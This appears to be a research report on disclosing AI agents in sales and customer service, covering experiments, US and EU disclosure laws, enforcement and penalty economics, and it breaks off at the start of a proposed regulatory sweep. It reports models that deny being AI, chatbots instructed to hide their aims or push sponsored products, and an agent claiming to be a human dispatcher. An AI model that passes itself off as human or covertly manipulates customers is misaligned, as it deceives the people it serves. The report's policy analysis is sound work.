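Expected incompetence is the explanation with the most direct support, because the lender's customers gave the disclosed chatbot low ratings. People with AI experience reacted less strongly, which also fits, since they may have learned to expect more. But customers gave their ratings after the call, and those who ended it early had heard less of what the chatbot knew. The low ratings could therefore be partly a result of leaving early as well as a cause of it.

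Dislike of machines is harder to isolate. A driver who hangs up right after the greeting may find machines unpleasant or may expect the call to waste his time. Disclosure reduced responses by only half as much when the agent hesitated and exclaimed. Saying "um" does not make an agent better at freight, so manner seems to matter apart from competence. A human-sounding voice may also have made some drivers doubt or overlook the disclosure.

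Customers' suspicion that they were being sold something probably explains little of the lender's loss. They were hearing a sales pitch whether the caller was a person or a chatbot, so they learned nothing new about the caller's motive when they found out it was a chatbot.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared telling people that a chatbot is AI with also telling them what it has been instructed to do. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. The label made no meaningful difference to how manipulative people found the conversation or how warmly they felt towards the bot. Disclosing the instructions made the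 bot seem more manipulative and less likeable.

However, 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, whether or not it was labelled. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when people learn that a caller they thought was human is an AI, as happened with the lender's chatbot.

People may also feel less obliged to a machine. In the debt-collection study, Choi and colleagues found that having humans take over from AI callers after six days closed much of the repayment gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones. This is only indirect evidence, because the lender did not vary disclosure. Something similar could happen in sales, where some people keep listening, or even buy, because they feel awkward turning a person down, and few would feel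 that way with a chatbot.

### Better judgment or fewer sales

The lender's disclosure protected customers if it stopped them from renewing a loan out of politeness or without thinking, but it led them to a worse decision if they refused a loan that suited them because they wrongly thought the chatbot incompetent. Luo and colleagues counted purchases, which can't distinguish these cases.

In the policy experiment, labelling the bot as an AI did not make people harder to persuade. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 points with it. It rose by only 6.3 points when people also saw the bot's instructions. This suggests that customers who already know they are talking to an AI would gain more from learning what the company has told it to do. But companies have a reason to keep those instructions quiet too, because people who saw them also found the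 campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far people's views moved but not whether they were right to move, so being harder to persuade doesn't necessarily mean judging better. The bot was instructed to argue from facts and evidence, and people who discount sound arguments because of who is making them may end up less well informed.

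Disclosing a commercial motive had much less effect in an experiment with actual products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly designated as sponsored. People using a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher chose one 22.4% of the time. With a chatbot instructed to push those books, the figure was 61.2%. When a warning and a "Sponsored" label were added, it was 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

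The stakes may explain the contrast with the policy experiment. Someone who wants a book and has no strong preference loses little by accepting a sponsored one. The label also showed only that a book was sponsored, whereas the policy card quoted the bot's instructions.

Of the studies here, Salvi and colleagues' also came closest to measuring regret. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after learning which books the chatbot had been promoting. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, compared with about one point in the search group. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels from the start, so early disclosure does not seem to have prevented the regret.

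Disclosure can also be useful even when it doesn't help customers judge an offer. Some people don't want to deal with a machine, whatever it is selling, and they can avoid it only if they know before the conversation starts. Companies that wait until the end of the call to disclose recover some of their lost sales, partly because these customers no longer have that choice.

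## What the disclosure laws require

Laws differ on when a company has to tell customers that its agent is an AI. One California law applies only to businesses that mean to deceive. A newer California law and a law in Maine depend on whether a reasonable person would take the agent for a human. Utah requires most businesses to disclose only when a customer asks, while the EU requires disclosure at the start of nearly every customer-service conversation.

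| Law | What triggers the duty | Who has the duty | Ordinary telephone calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 (2018) | Intent to deceive, in order to make a sale or influence a vote | Anyone using a bot | Almost certainly not covered |
| California, AB 1609 (2026) | A reasonable person is likely to take the agent for a human | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | Covered |
| Maine (2025) | The agent may lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human | Anyone trading with consumers | Covered |
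| Utah (2025) | The customer clearly asks, or a licensed professional uses AI for something high-risk | Sellers and licensed professionals | Covered |
| EU, Article 50 of the AI Act | Any direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | The provider of the AI system | Covered |

An invented case shows how much the laws differ. Suppose a phone company's website sells phone plans through a chat agent called "Jessica", with a photograph of a smiling woman beside the name. Nothing in the chat mentions AI.

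### Intent to deceive: SB 1001

*Bots* (2018), a California law usually called SB 1001, took effect on 1 July 2019. It bans using a bot to deceive someone in California, but only when several conditions are all met.

The law applies only if the agent is a bot, which it defines as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. Jessica probably counts as an account, since its messages appear under a name and a picture as an account's do. The phone company might argue otherwise, because the definition fits a fake social media profile better than a chat window. It would have a better case that Jessica isn't a bot if a salesperson took over halfway through each chat, because a person would then have written much of it.

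The conversation also has to take place online, which a chat on a public website clearly does.

A violation also requires that the company intend to mislead the customer about the bot's artificial identity. A human first name is weak evidence of intent, the photograph is stronger, and an instruction never to admit being an AI would be stronger still. A company could also mislead customers without intending to, since many models in the tests described earlier denied being AI when their instructions gave them only a name and a personality.

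The hardest condition to meet is that the company must hide that Jessica is a bot in order to knowingly deceive the customer about what the messages say. If Jessica correctly writes that the plan costs $40 a month, the customer is mistaken only about who wrote the message, so on a literal reading the company has done nothing unlawful. If Jessica adds "I switched to this plan last year and my bill went down", the content is also false, and the customer believes it only because Jessica seems to be a person.

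A message from "Jessica in sales" implies a human author, but that alone probably doesn't make its content false under the law. If it did, the words about content would add nothing to the words about identity, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law redundant. Summaries often omit the condition about content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, describes SB 1001 as a ban on bots that pose as humans to induce sales or influence elections, which makes the law sound much stronger than it is.

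SB 1001 applies only when the purpose is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. Jessica meets this condition, but an agent that only explained a bill or booked an engineer's visit would not. Much routine service work therefore falls outside the law, however convincing the agent is.

Finally, the company escapes liability under SB 1001 if it discloses that Jessica is a bot. The disclosure has to be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people Jessica talks to. "Hi, I'm Jessica, an AI assistant" would probably be enough. SB 1001 sets no deadline for disclosure, so it does not expressly rule out disclosing after the customer has decided, as the lender in the previous section tried to do. But a disclosure that late hardly seems designed to inform anyone. Disclosure would not excuse false claims about the plan, because other consumer laws still apply.

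On this reading, SB 1001 probably does not require the company to disclose that Jessica is an AI, as long as the plan Jessica sells is described honestly.

### Telephone calls and the ten-million-user figure

SB 1001 almost certainly doesn't cover ordinary telephone calls. The law defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. A call to someone's phone number doesn't appear on any of these, and it is hard to describe a voice agent on a phone line as an online account.

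The software behind a voice agent is arguably a digital application, but the person who picks up the phone is not using it as one. The boundary is harder to draw for a voice agent that talks to customers inside a company's app. Some transactions would also cross it. The freight system described earlier negotiated on WhatsApp and then telephoned if there was no deal, so its messages would count as online and its calls probably wouldn't.

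SB 1001 covers bots on websites of any size, including a small shop's, though many people also think it applies only to very large sites. The ban uses the word "online", which the law defines without a minimum size. The law separately defines an "online platform" as a site or application with at least ten million monthly US visitors or users for most of the past year. That term appears only in a later clause, under which the law imposes no duty on the service providers of such platforms, such as web hosts.

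The definition is probably left over from an earlier draft. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), the March 2018 version would have required online platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, respond to the reports and regularly send figures to the state's Attorney General. A size limit would have made sense for those duties, but the legislature later removed them. The confusion persists in the Assembly committee's 2025 analysis, which describes existing law as defining a bot as an account "on an online platform", although the enacted definition does not include those words.

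### The reasonable-person test: AB 1609

California's newer law, AB 1609, drops the intent requirement. Signed on 28 September 2026 and in force from 1 January 2027, it applies to customer service by large companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) explains that the requirement was dropped because a chatbot built on generative AI can deceive customers whether or not the business wants it to.

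The final text, published in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers any business with more than $500 million in annual national revenue that provides goods and services to people living in California. It defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in natural language and that a business uses for service or support relating to a sale or delivery. The definition includes voice agents, because it isn't limited to text and other parts of the law deal with telephone service. The law less clearly covers debt collection, because a call about an overdue loan may not relate to a sale or delivery, although the state's collection agencies joined the opposition to the bill.

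A covered business must never represent its agent as human. It must also give a clear and conspicuous disclosure if a reasonable person dealing with the agent is "likely to be misled" into thinking it is human. Earlier versions said "would be misled", which is harder to prove.

The disclosure has to be in the medium the agent uses. On the telephone, that means saying it aloud, so a notice on the company's website would not be enough. As in SB 1001, there is no rule about when in the conversation the disclosure must come. But a company that waited until just before the sale would be taking a risk, because the customer has probably been misled for several minutes by then.

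AB 1609 does not expressly require an AI agent to say whether it is human when asked. But an agent that answers "Yes, I'm human" breaks the ban on representing it as human, which applies even if no reasonable person would believe the answer. An evasive reply such as "I'm here to help with your plan" is harder to classify because it doesn't state that the agent is human, but it could help to show that customers are likely to be misled.

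#### The route to a human

Customers can also ask for a person. During business hours, the company must let them do this with an ordinary command, menu choice or spoken request. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. After that, it must try not to keep them on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. Emails, web forms and voicemail messages don't start the 15-minute period.

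The good-faith standard applies to these waiting times but not to disclosure. A company that used reasonable methods can use that standard as a defence if someone still waited 20 minutes, but not if its agent passed as human without a disclosure.

Disclosure also affects how useful the route to a human is. A customer who believes that Jessica is a person has no reason to ask for a human, and may blame a series of unhelpful answers on a poorly trained clerk.

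#### The exemptions and the phone plan

AB 1609 exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, consumer reporting agencies, and lines meant only for employees or for dealings between businesses. It also exempts telecommunications and water services that are subject to certain rules of the state's Public Utilities Commission and comply with them. Its definition of services excludes free services.

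That last exemption could exempt Jessica from AB 1609. If the commission's rules for telecommunications services cover the phone plan and the company complies with them, the company would not have to follow any of AB 1609, including the disclosure duty and the ban on posing as human as well as the waiting-time rules. Exempting a company from the waiting-time rules makes some sense if it already has to meet service standards, but it is harder to see why it should also be free to present a chat agent as a person. SB 1001 would still apply, but its ban is much narrower.

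AB 1609 has a smaller gap for new customers. It covers service to prospective customers but uses a person's account address to determine whether they live in California, and someone shopping for a first phone plan has no account yet.

### What businesses objected to

Business groups fought AB 1609 mainly over staffing. In their letter *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and 18 other groups devoted several pages to time limits, scope and liability but did not object to the disclosure duty.

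Its main argument is that fixed time limits push staff to hurry, which leads to mistakes and weakens security checks. Companies also need to be able to put a fraud report or a gas leak ahead of a routine question. A company that can't rely on callbacks may have to staff for its busiest hour all day.

These arguments had more force against the original bill. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised a version from March that gave companies only five minutes to find a human and capped total hold time at ten. By June, when the Chamber wrote its letter, the limits had risen to 15 minutes and an hour, and companies only had to make a good-faith effort. The legislature then accepted several of the Chamber's remaining requests.

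| What CalChamber asked for in June | What the final law provides |
|---|---|
| Judge residence by the account owner's address | The customer's account address decides |
| Name outages and power shutoffs as valid excuses | Both named |
| Properly exempt lines used only between businesses | Exempt |
| Allow more time for appointments and callbacks, such as 48 hours | One business day |
| Leave out prospective customers | Still included |
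| Require a human only when the chatbot can't solve the problem | Customers can ask without trying the chatbot first |

Another objection was that the bill could discourage companies from using AI at all. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes InternetWorks, a trade group, as saying that offering a chatbot to even a few users could oblige a company to provide human support for everyone. Companies might then drop useful AI tools and rely on help pages instead. That was a reasonable worry about the April version, which applied only to businesses with a customer service chatbot. The final law requires every large business, with or without a chatbot, to provide a route to a human, so dropping the chatbot no longer avoids the duty. However, the Chamber complained about this expansion.

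A branch of the Communications Workers of America sponsored the bill, arguing that AI was displacing call-centre workers as well as frustrating customers. Disclosure was a fairly small part of either side's argument.

### How convincing does an agent have to be?

Maine's law is a much shorter version of the same test. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) bars anyone from using a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear and conspicuous notice. It covers speech as well as text, has no revenue threshold, and extends to "any other computer technology". "May mislead" seems a lower bar than California's "likely to be misled". In Maine, the phone company would have to disclose that Jessica is not human if the agent had a realistic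 chance of passing as human.

In both states, the duty to disclose depends on how well people can detect AI, which the experiments in earlier sections tried to measure. Their results would support different conclusions about whether disclosure is required.

| Test | Share who took the AI for a human | Did people know AI was involved when they met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, teammates in text chats | 68% | No |
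| Queen Mary experiments, cloned voices | 58% | Yes |
| Queen Mary experiments, generic voices | 41% | Yes |
| Suzuki and colleagues, HeartBot text messages | 34% | No |
| Li and colleagues, speech-to-speech systems | 7% to 31% | Yes |

Neither law defines "likely" as a percentage. If it means more than half, only the agents in the top two rows would have to disclose. But a reasonable person in law isn't simply the average participant in an experiment, and a court might well require disclosure from an agent that fools a third of its customers.

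The tests in which people expected AI probably also understate the problem, since customers get no such warning. A phone company, however, could cite the speech results to argue that most people recognise a voice agent without help. Both sides could cite respectable studies, but none of these studies tested the company's own agent on its own customers.

Growing public suspicion makes the test even harder to apply. The test depends on how many people mistake the AI agent for a human, which is 100% minus the hit rate, and ignores the false alarm rate. The hypothetical listener from the first section, with a d′ of about 0.9, catches 70% of AI agents and mistakes the other 30% for people. If that listener becomes suspicious enough to call half of all humans AI, the hit rate rises to about 82% and only 18% of the agents pass as human. The company then has a stronger argument that it doesn't need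 to disclose, even though the listener is no better at telling AI agents from humans.

A company must also make this judgment about its own agent before anyone complains, and customers who don't realize they were talking to an AI won't complain. Neither law requires the company to test its judgment. It can avoid the question by always disclosing, but the lender that lost four-fifths of its sales when it disclosed would have had a strong reason to look for an alternative.

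### Disclosure on request: Utah

Since May 2025, Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has required a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it when the customer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether the other party is human. The law doesn't require anyone to judge how convincing the agent is.

Asking "Am I talking to a real person?" would surely trigger Utah's disclosure rule. *RealityTest* participants often checked by asking questions like "Where did you grow up?", which would not trigger it. The rule therefore does little for customers who only hint at their doubts, and nothing for those who never become suspicious.

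Stricter rules apply to occupations that require a licence or certificate from the state's Department of Commerce. Professionals in these occupations who use generative AI in a high-risk interaction must disclose it without being asked, aloud at the start of a spoken conversation or in writing before a written one. High-risk interactions include collecting health, financial or biometric data and giving personal advice, such as medical or legal advice, that someone might rely on for an important decision. Jessica might take a customer's bank details, but selling phone plans isn't one of these licensed occupations, so the phone company doesn't have to disclose the AI until someone asks.

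Scripted agents may fall outside Utah's law, which defines generative AI as a system trained on data that produces "non-scripted outputs" with little or no human oversight. The lender's chatbot followed a highly structured script, and the Chinese debt-collection agent chose its next line from a few categories of reply. A customer would find either of them just as hard to question, but a company using one in Utah probably would not have to answer truthfully under this law.

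Utah also can't bring an enforcement action over a missed disclosure if the agent makes clear, at the start and throughout the conversation, that it is generative AI, not human, or an AI assistant. For many businesses, this may be easier than ensuring that an agent recognises every clear question and answers it properly, which the models in the earlier tests often failed to do.

### A general duty: the EU's Article 50

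Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be informed when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is already obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

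The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI has applied to both old and new systems since 2 August 2026. Reports of a delay concern a different part of Article 50, the requirement to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content. Providers of systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to add that mark.

The Commission limits the exception for obvious AI to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI. This is a very narrow reading of the text, which refers to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" and resembles California's reasonable-person test. The Commission adds that people's general awareness of chatbots does not mean that they recognise one when they meet it, which is consistent with the experiments. A provider can't rely on the exception if the audience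 includes children, older people or others who might find the AI harder to recognise. Most customer-service lines are open to everyone, so the exception covers almost none of them.

The European Commission's examples of obvious AI are mostly specialist tools, such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers. It lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that must disclose that they are AI if users may mistake their replies for a human's. An agent that fooled one customer in five might not have to disclose this in California, where someone would have to show that it was likely to mislead. It would clearly have to do so in the EU, where the provider has to show that the AI is obvious.

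The guidelines are also more specific than the American laws about what counts as disclosure. Disclosure has to come no later than the first interaction, so it can't wait until the customer has decided. On the telephone, the agent should say something like "This is an AI-powered assistant" at the beginning. A tone by itself, a line in the terms and conditions, or a vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough. The freight agent's phrase "intelligent customer service", followed by its claim to be the dispatcher, might well fail this standard.

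One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled, such as in financial advice, insurance and complaints. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused during the conversation. That would probably cover a customer who asks Jessica how long she has worked there, whereas Utah's law would let the agent answer that question in character.

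An employee who uses AI to draft replies doesn't have to disclose it under Article 50, as long as they properly review the text and send it themselves. A business can't avoid the duty to disclose merely by giving staff the option to step in.

The duty falls on the provider, which may not be the business the customer is dealing with. The phone company is the provider if it had Jessica built and runs it under its own name, but if it uses a supplier's agent unchanged, the supplier is the provider. The Commission says providers must keep people informed regardless of who is using the system. This is demanding, because a one-sentence instruction stopped most of the tested models from disclosing. A supplier that lets businesses write any instructions they like may need to build in a disclosure that those businesses can't switch off.

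### Disclosure at first contact: AB 410 and a federal bill

California came fairly close to a general duty of its own. AB 410, in the version printed as the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), would have rewritten SB 1001 to require anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously to make sure the bot disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person, answered any question about its identity truthfully, and did not try to mislead anyone about its identity. The duty would no longer have depended on intent or the content of the messages, and it would have extended well beyond sales and elections.

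Under the proposed law, Jessica would have had to open with a disclosure, even to explain a customer's bill. The law might also have covered telephone calls. It widened "bot" to include an automated "application", and the Assembly committee's analysis discussed lifelike telephone voices at length, including Bland AI's mock call. But it kept the word "online" and that word's old definition, so whether it covered calls would have remained open to argument.

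Even AB 410 included a form of reasonable-person test. Amendments limited the bill to bots that a reasonable person could believe were human, to exclude obvious cases such as cartoon characters in video games. "Could believe" is an easier standard to meet than "likely to be misled", and nearly any fluent agent would probably have met it.

The committee also considered whether companies could comply. An opening disclosure is easy, because the agent can give it before the customer has said anything. It is harder to guarantee that the agent will answer truthfully when asked if it is an AI. For this, the committee pointed to automated methods that generate large numbers of trick questions to test a chatbot before release. The committee was probably too optimistic about these methods, given how often later models failed to disclose when asked.

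The Assembly passed AB 410, but the Senate Appropriations Committee placed it on its suspense file, where costly bills wait for a decision. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the committee held the bill there on 29 August 2025, which ended its progress. AB 1609 later took up part of the proposal for customer service at large companies, but without the express duties to disclose at first contact and to answer questions.

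A bill proposed by two US senators would also require contact-centre agents to say immediately where they are or whether they are AI, and to transfer customers to a US call centre on request, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. When the committee wrote in June 2026, federal efforts of this kind had not succeeded.

### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to AB 410 on free-speech grounds. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. EFF argued that requiring all bots, not only deceptive ones, to disclose that they are bots served no significant public interest and was unconstitutional. It pointed out that people write the answers a simple question-and-answer bot gives and the code for more sophisticated bots.

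The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that software has no free-speech rights, so the question is whether a rule restricts the speech of the people behind it. A bot that repeats prewritten answers conveys its author's message, but nobody chooses a generative AI system's words in advance, so their link to any person's speech is weaker. The committee drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court, who suggested that constitutional protection may shrink as an AI system makes more of the decisions itself.

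This part of the reply is less convincing for customer service, because a company often gives its agent detailed instructions about what to offer and how to describe it. The agent's sales pitch may therefore be very close to what the company wants to say. The committee accepted that some bots might follow a person's message so closely that the law would affect that person's rights.

Its other argument, which applies better to companies' agents, is that a disclosure rule lets a bot say anything as long as people know it is a bot, and courts tend to judge such rules less strictly than bans on speech. The committee also thought that people have a strong interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human wherever they might reasonably be mistaken. The case for disclosure is stronger still when a business is making a sale, because American courts generally give commercial speech less protection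 than political or artistic speech.

EFF's objection is therefore strongest against a rule like AB 410, which would have covered satire, art and political argument. AB 1609 covers only customer service, and the Chamber never mentions free speech in its long letter opposing the bill.

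## How the disclosure laws are enforced

Three web searches and a news search in late 2026 found no lawsuit, settlement or ruling under SB 1001, which took effect in July 2019. One search each for Maine and Utah also found no case. The searches did not cover the EU, where the disclosure duty has applied only since August 2026. They would also miss warning letters, unpublished settlements and many county court filings, so cases may well exist.

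### Cases under older laws

Prosecutors who pursue AI companies tend to use laws written before generative AI. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) lists consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws among those they use. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the case is about deceptive safety claims and dangerous models, not AI agents that pass for human staff.

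Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) describes a private lawsuit by Taylor, a Californian customer who telephoned a Domino's restaurant to order pizza and gave her name, address and card details to what she thought was an employee. She alleges that an AI system run by another company, ConverseNow, handled and recorded the call. The court let her case go ahead under California's wiretap law, which allows individuals to sue and claim $5,000 per violation. SB 1001 would probably not have helped her, because she ordered by telephone and does not seem to have been misled about what she was buying.

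The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices even where no law mentions bots. The law firm Perkins Coie thinks the FTC may consider some undisclosed bots deceptive, and that the risk is greatest where a company took steps to make people believe they were dealing with a human.

The FTC has brought at least one similar case. In 2014 it settled with JDI Dating, a British company whose websites sent new members computer-generated messages from invented admirers and made them pay to reply. But JDI also deceived members about what they were buying, since there was nobody to meet. A case would be harder to make against a company that sells a real phone plan on honest terms and misleads customers only about whether the agent is human. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act unless the act breaks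 a specific rule or an earlier order.

### Who may sue and for how much

SB 1001 does not specify who may enforce it or what a court may award, as the Association of Business Trial Lawyers (ABTL, 2019) noted before the law took effect. In practice, SB 1001 would be enforced under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice. According to Perkins Coie, the Unfair Competition Law allows the Attorney General to seek up to $2,500 per violation and a court order to stop the violations.

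Customers might also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. In *No Bots About It*, Anscombe, Sheridan and Brooks expected class-action lawyers to argue that a breach of SB 1001 is an "unlawful" practice, or that tricking customers with a bot is a "fraudulent" one. But a private plaintiff under the law must have lost money or property, and can recover only that loss, not damages. Someone who bought a decent phone plan at the advertised price would have little to claim.

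AB 410, the failed California bill, would have filled the gap. Amendments described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection authorized the Attorney General, district attorneys, county counsel, city attorneys and city prosecutors to enforce the bill. The penalty would have been $1,000 per violation.

AB 1609 leaves enforcement to public prosecutors. Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law "does not establish a private right of action" but leaves remedies under other laws untouched. A customer who lost money could therefore try to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and a court would have to decide whether the legislature meant to prevent such suits.

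CalMatters' record of the bill's successive versions shows that early drafts penalised only a "pattern or practice" of violations, whereas the final law penalises a single one. The legislature also dropped provisions that would have let the Attorney General write detailed regulations and required companies to run a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach a human. Without that process, prosecutors will have fewer complaints to work from.

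Maine and Utah attach their rules to existing consumer laws. Under *Communications with Consumers via Artificial Intelligence* (Maine Legislature, 2025), a breach violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act. The law firm Verrill (2025) puts the penalty at up to $1,000 per violation and says that consumers may also sue, though the act requires them to have lost money or property. In Utah, the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the rules (Utah Legislature, 2025). Gephardt's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws* reports fines of up to $2,500 per violation. *AI Disclosure in Customer Service* (Gomez, 2026) reports far larger penalties in the EU, of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

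| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Can a customer sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1001 | Public prosecutors, through the Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Perhaps, through the same law, after losing money or property |
| AB 1609 | Public prosecutors | $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation | Not under AB 1609 itself |
| Maine | Attorney General | $1,000 per violation | Yes, after losing money or property |
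| Utah | Division of Consumer Protection | $2,500 per violation | Possibly, under the older consumer sales law |
| EU, Article 50 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Anyone can complain to the authority |

### Why few cases reach a prosecutor

Most consumer cases start with complaints, but customers who take an AI agent for a person don't know they have anything to complain about. Those who do notice may have lost only a few minutes. A complaint can even help the company, since it shows that at least one customer was not misled. If customers recognised the agent in 30% of 10,000 conversations and complained about one in a thousand of those, the state would receive three complaints.

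Some complaints would also be about human staff mistaken for AI agents. When one call in ten came from an AI agent, the hypothetical listener in the first section was wrong in more than four out of five "AI" verdicts. A regulator that took complaints at face value could investigate a call centre whose staff are people reading from scripts.

The company holds the best evidence of whether a machine handled the call. Prosecutors can demand its records, but they need some reason to ask, and the records may be incomplete. A speech-to-speech agent can work without a transcript, so a company that doesn't record its calls may be unable to show whether the agent disclosed that it was a machine.

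Missing records can also reduce a penalty. In 2022 a California appeals court cut about $42 million from a penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because the state had counted conversations between sales staff and doctors without proving what the staff had said.

SB 1001 also requires proof of intent. A sales experiment in which the company tried disclosure, saw purchases fall and switched it off would be strong evidence, because the company would have documented its motive. But if the model denied being an AI without being told to, a prosecutor might find only a name and a job description in the files. Besides intent, the prosecutor would have to show deception about the content of the messages. AB 1609 and Maine's law avoid both problems, but under them the prosecutor has to argue about how convincing the agent was.

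The last obstacle is getting a prosecutor to take the case. An undisclosed agent may cost each customer little or nothing, and the prosecutor's office also has to handle data breaches, scams and a lawsuit against OpenAI. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state's Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce its new AI laws.

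### What a company gains by staying silent

Whether a penalty deters a company depends heavily on how the court counts violations. Suppose an undisclosed agent holds 10,000 sales conversations and makes 200 sales at a margin of $100 each, earning $20,000. If disclosure cut sales by 79.7%, as it did for the lender's chatbot, the company would make about 41 sales and earn $4,060. The company therefore earns about $15,940 more by not disclosing, or $1.59 per conversation.

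The table compares that gain with the maximum penalties. Each percentage is the break-even chance of being caught and fined the maximum. If the actual chance is higher, the expected penalty exceeds the gain from not disclosing.

| What counts as one violation | SB 1001 | AB 1609 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole campaign | $2,500; silence pays even if caught | $5,000; silence pays even if caught |
| Each day, over 20 days | $50,000; 32% | $195,000; 8% |
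| Each sale | $500,000; 3.2% | About $2 million; 0.8% |
| Each conversation | $25 million; 0.06% | About $100 million; 0.02% |

The SB 1001 column assumes that the conversations take place online.

California courts decide how to count violations case by case. In a 1973 case about encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who heard the misrepresentations, not the number of false statements. That suggests one violation per customer. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, or $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications. Courts can also count by the day, as one did when it ordered the online retailer Overstock to pay $6.8 million for misleading price comparisons, a judgment upheld in 2017.

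Those cases arose under the Unfair Competition Law and its companion law on false advertising. AB 1609 has its own penalty clause, which does not specify whether violations are counted by conversation, customer or day. The counting method matters even more under that clause because each violation after the first can cost twice as much as the first.

A judge is unlikely to impose $25 million for a gain of $16,000, because the Unfair Competition Law requires judges to consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, and what the defendant can afford. But a much smaller penalty could deter the company. If it had a one in 100 chance of being caught, a penalty of $159 per conversation would cancel the gain. At one in 1,000, it would take about $1,590, still below the $2,500 maximum. California's penalties therefore look high enough if courts count each conversation as a violation,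 and the small chance of being caught is the bigger weakness.

The example also uses the largest sales loss in the experiments, which came from a single product at one lender. If disclosure cut sales by 10%, a company would gain only $2,000 by staying silent, less than a single $2,500 penalty. Being caught could also bring legal fees and bad publicity. The incentive to risk a penalty is therefore weak when customers barely react to disclosure and becomes strong when a company would lose most of its sales.

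### The gap between companies' and customers' reports

Companies may also fail to disclose without realising it. In Twilio's *How to Scale Automation Without Losing Customer Confidence*, 81% of brands said their AI agents identify themselves immediately, but only 22% of consumers said the same. The survey ran in 18 markets in April and May 2026 and covered 7,652 recent online shoppers and 660 senior managers at companies with at least 500 employees.

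The 59-point gap does not measure how often companies break the law. The shoppers weren't necessarily customers of the managers' companies. Managers each answered for one company, so a few large companies that don't disclose could affect many shoppers' answers but few managers' answers. Customers may have forgotten or overlooked a disclosure, which would lower the 22%. They also can't count undisclosed agents that they took for people, which would raise it. Twilio sells software for checking whether agents disclose, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a large gap.

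Twilio's *Your customers don't hate AI* offers plausible explanations for the gap, though. The disclosure may sit in a small welcome message that the customer scrolls past, or appear on the website but not in text messages. A voice agent may say it once, quickly, before the caller is paying attention. Managers see the line in the agent's instructions and assume that customers hear it.

SB 1001 would not apply to such mistakes, because the company did not intend to deceive anyone. AB 1609 could, because its good-faith defence covers only the requirement to provide a way to reach a human. AB 1609 also excuses failures caused by unforeseen circumstances beyond a company's reasonable control, but a company would struggle to argue that this excuses a faulty disclosure it had never checked.

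### Test calls and transcripts

Regulators don't have to wait for complaints. California Attorney General's *Privacy & Identity Theft* describes "investigative sweeps", in which the office checks privacy compliance across an industry. Sweeps led to settlements with the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022 and later with Sling TV, a streaming service. A sweep for undisclosed AI agents could work like this:

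1. Testers contact companies in one industry with routine errands, using every channel that customers use, and note whether the agent says it is an AI and when.
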